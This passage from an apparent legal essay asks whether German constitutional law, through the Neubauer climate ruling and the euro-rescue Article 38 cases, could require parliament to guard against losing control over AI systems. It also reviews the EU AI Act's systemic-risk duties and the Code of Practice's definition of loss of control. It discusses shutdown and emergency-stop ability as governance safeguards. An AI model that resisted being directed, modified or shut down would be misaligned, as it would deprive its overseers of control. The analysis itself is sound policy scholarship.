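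She could instead look for laws that hand decisions over to machines. Since 2017, the German Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue fully automated decisions if another legal provision permits it and an official would have had no discretion. If parliament extended this to decisions that require judgment, that would be a specific act a court could review. But a complaint about one automation law could fail for the same reason as the complaint about a motorway speed limit, which concerned only a single measure.

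The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a general framework, but the German court does not ordinarily review EU legislation against the fundamental rights in the Basic Law. It could review the Climate Change Act because EU law had not fully determined its content, whereas the EU has written most of the rules for the most capable AI models.

### What the euro rescue decisions protect

Germans' constitutional right to elect the Bundestag, under Article 38 of the Basic Law, avoids some of these difficulties. The euro rescue decisions that the court cited in paragraph 122 of *Neubauer* concern this right.

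In its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, the court held that this right covers more than casting a ballot, since a vote has little effect if the elected parliament no longer decides anything important. A voter can therefore complain if parliament gives away the substance of its powers, even if she is no worse off than other voters.

The Federal Constitutional Court (2011) applied this to the financial crisis, after Germany agreed to guarantee large loans to Greece and other euro countries. The complainants included five professors who feared parliament was losing control of the country's money. If the guarantees fell due, later parliaments would have to pay, and the representatives people elected would have little left to decide.

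BVerfG's *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 7. September 2011* (2011) rejects the complaints but describes Article 38 as protecting voters against a loss of substance in their power to govern themselves, above all through far-reaching transfers of the Bundestag's tasks to supranational institutions. A voter can invoke it where there is an obvious danger that the powers of the present or a future Bundestag will become so hollow that parliament can no longer carry out the voters' will, in law or in practice.

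Parliament therefore may not give up its overall responsibility for the budget. Breidthardt (2011), in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts*, reported for Reuters that the government had to get approval from parliament's budget committee before granting aid, and that the court warned its ruling was no "blank cheque" for later rescues. The amount of the guarantees would have been unconstitutional only if parliament's control of the budget had become practically meaningless for an appreciable time.

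In 2012 the court allowed Germany to join a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, provided that German liability stayed below about €190 billion unless parliament approved more. It confirmed this ruling in 2014. The European Parliamentary Research Service summarises the case law in four requirements. Germany must respect the Bundestag's control of the budget, obtain its consent in advance, give it influence over how the money is spent and limit Germany's share in large rescue packages.

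### Whether reliance on AI hollows out parliament

Suppose parliament lets an AI system set the level of every welfare benefit each year. After a decade, the payments depend so heavily on the system that a new majority can't change the system's decisions without cutting off millions of people. The new parliament still has the legal power to repeal the law but can hardly use it. This resembles the danger in the euro cases. The loss of parliament's power would itself be the injury, so a voter who complained would not need to rely on a carbon budget or a later restriction on her own freedom.

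The euro cases, however, concerned commitments that parliament had approved, and the treaty liability would have bound later parliaments. Reliance on AI usually grows without a vote. A ministry buys software, officials get used to following its recommendations, and after some years nobody can explain how they would decide without it. The software has no legal power over the Bundestag, which can pass a new law at any time. To win, the voter would have to show an obvious danger that such a law would be useless in practice. The court's wording allows this argument, but the voter could not point to a sum of money, as the complainants in the euro cases could.

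They also failed to stop a single rescue package. They won only conditions, and a voter who complained about AI could probably hope for something similar. Parliament might have to consent before the government hands over a whole class of decisions to an AI system, and keep some influence over how the system makes them. It might also have to ensure that the handover can be reversed. In its 2009 ruling on the Treaty of Lisbon, the court stressed that Germany could leave the European Union. The counterpart for an AI system would be the ability to switch it off and go on governing. Officials could test this every year by running the benefit office without the system for a week.

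Article 38 does not help people against private companies they have come to depend on, because parliament never had the power to run a bank's software. It also protects only citizens who are entitled to vote. The nurse qualifies, but some of the minors who succeeded in *Neubauer* might not, although they would live with the consequences the longest.

### Loss of control in EU law

EU law already requires some developers to guard against a loss of control. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can result from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.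 The risk must also be able to spread at scale to products that companies build with the model.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that such laws rely too heavily on the scale of pretraining. Later models have disproved his suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but his concern about measuring only part of a model's development closely resembles Kaplan's.

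The Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention loss of control, but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists it as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

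The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the beginning of a legal basis for an emergency stop.

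These rules help the nurse in one respect. The EU's legislature has accepted that the most capable models may harm fundamental rights, and that developers must act on foreseeable harm before it happens. A government that helped to adopt the Act could hardly dismiss the subject as science fiction. But the Act allows the Commission to recall a model without requiring it to, so no later restriction is inevitable, and the Act does not give the nurse a right to make the Commission use its powers.

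She could still argue that the rules don't cover the danger she has in mind. Their test is whether people can control each model individually. In her example, each model might have passed that test when the hospital or the grid operator bought it. People lose control because so much depends on the systems together that nobody can turn them off without serious harm.

### Restrictions now and benefits later

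Strict AI rules restrict people's freedom immediately. Companies can invoke occupational freedom, and researchers have a particularly strong position because the Basic Law lets the state limit freedom of research only to protect other constitutional interests. Enforcement could also be intrusive if officials had to monitor who owns powerful computers. A judge worried about the emergency stop of 2040 would have to weigh it against real restrictions today.

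Delay may also deprive later generations of benefits. In their post, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks. They also think competition helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's obvious interest in this argument does not make it wrong.

The usual reply is that a later parliament can relax a rule that was too strict but may be unable to regain lost control. This is a good reason for caution, but the deaths of patients waiting for a delayed treatment are also irreversible. Limits can also create an emergency. Stein-Perlman warns that researchers would keep finding better methods while a cap on capability was in force, so models could improve very suddenly when it ended.

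*Neubauer* offers some guidance on striking the balance. Applied to AI, the court's demand for early planning would favour rules that state in advance what developers and public authorities must show before they take the next step. OpenAI's proposal has this form, but the companies would agree on the limits among themselves. OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds" of AI systems, but that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. If limits on AI determine how much freedom people keep, then under the Karlsruhe court's reasoning about emission amounts, parliament would have to set them.
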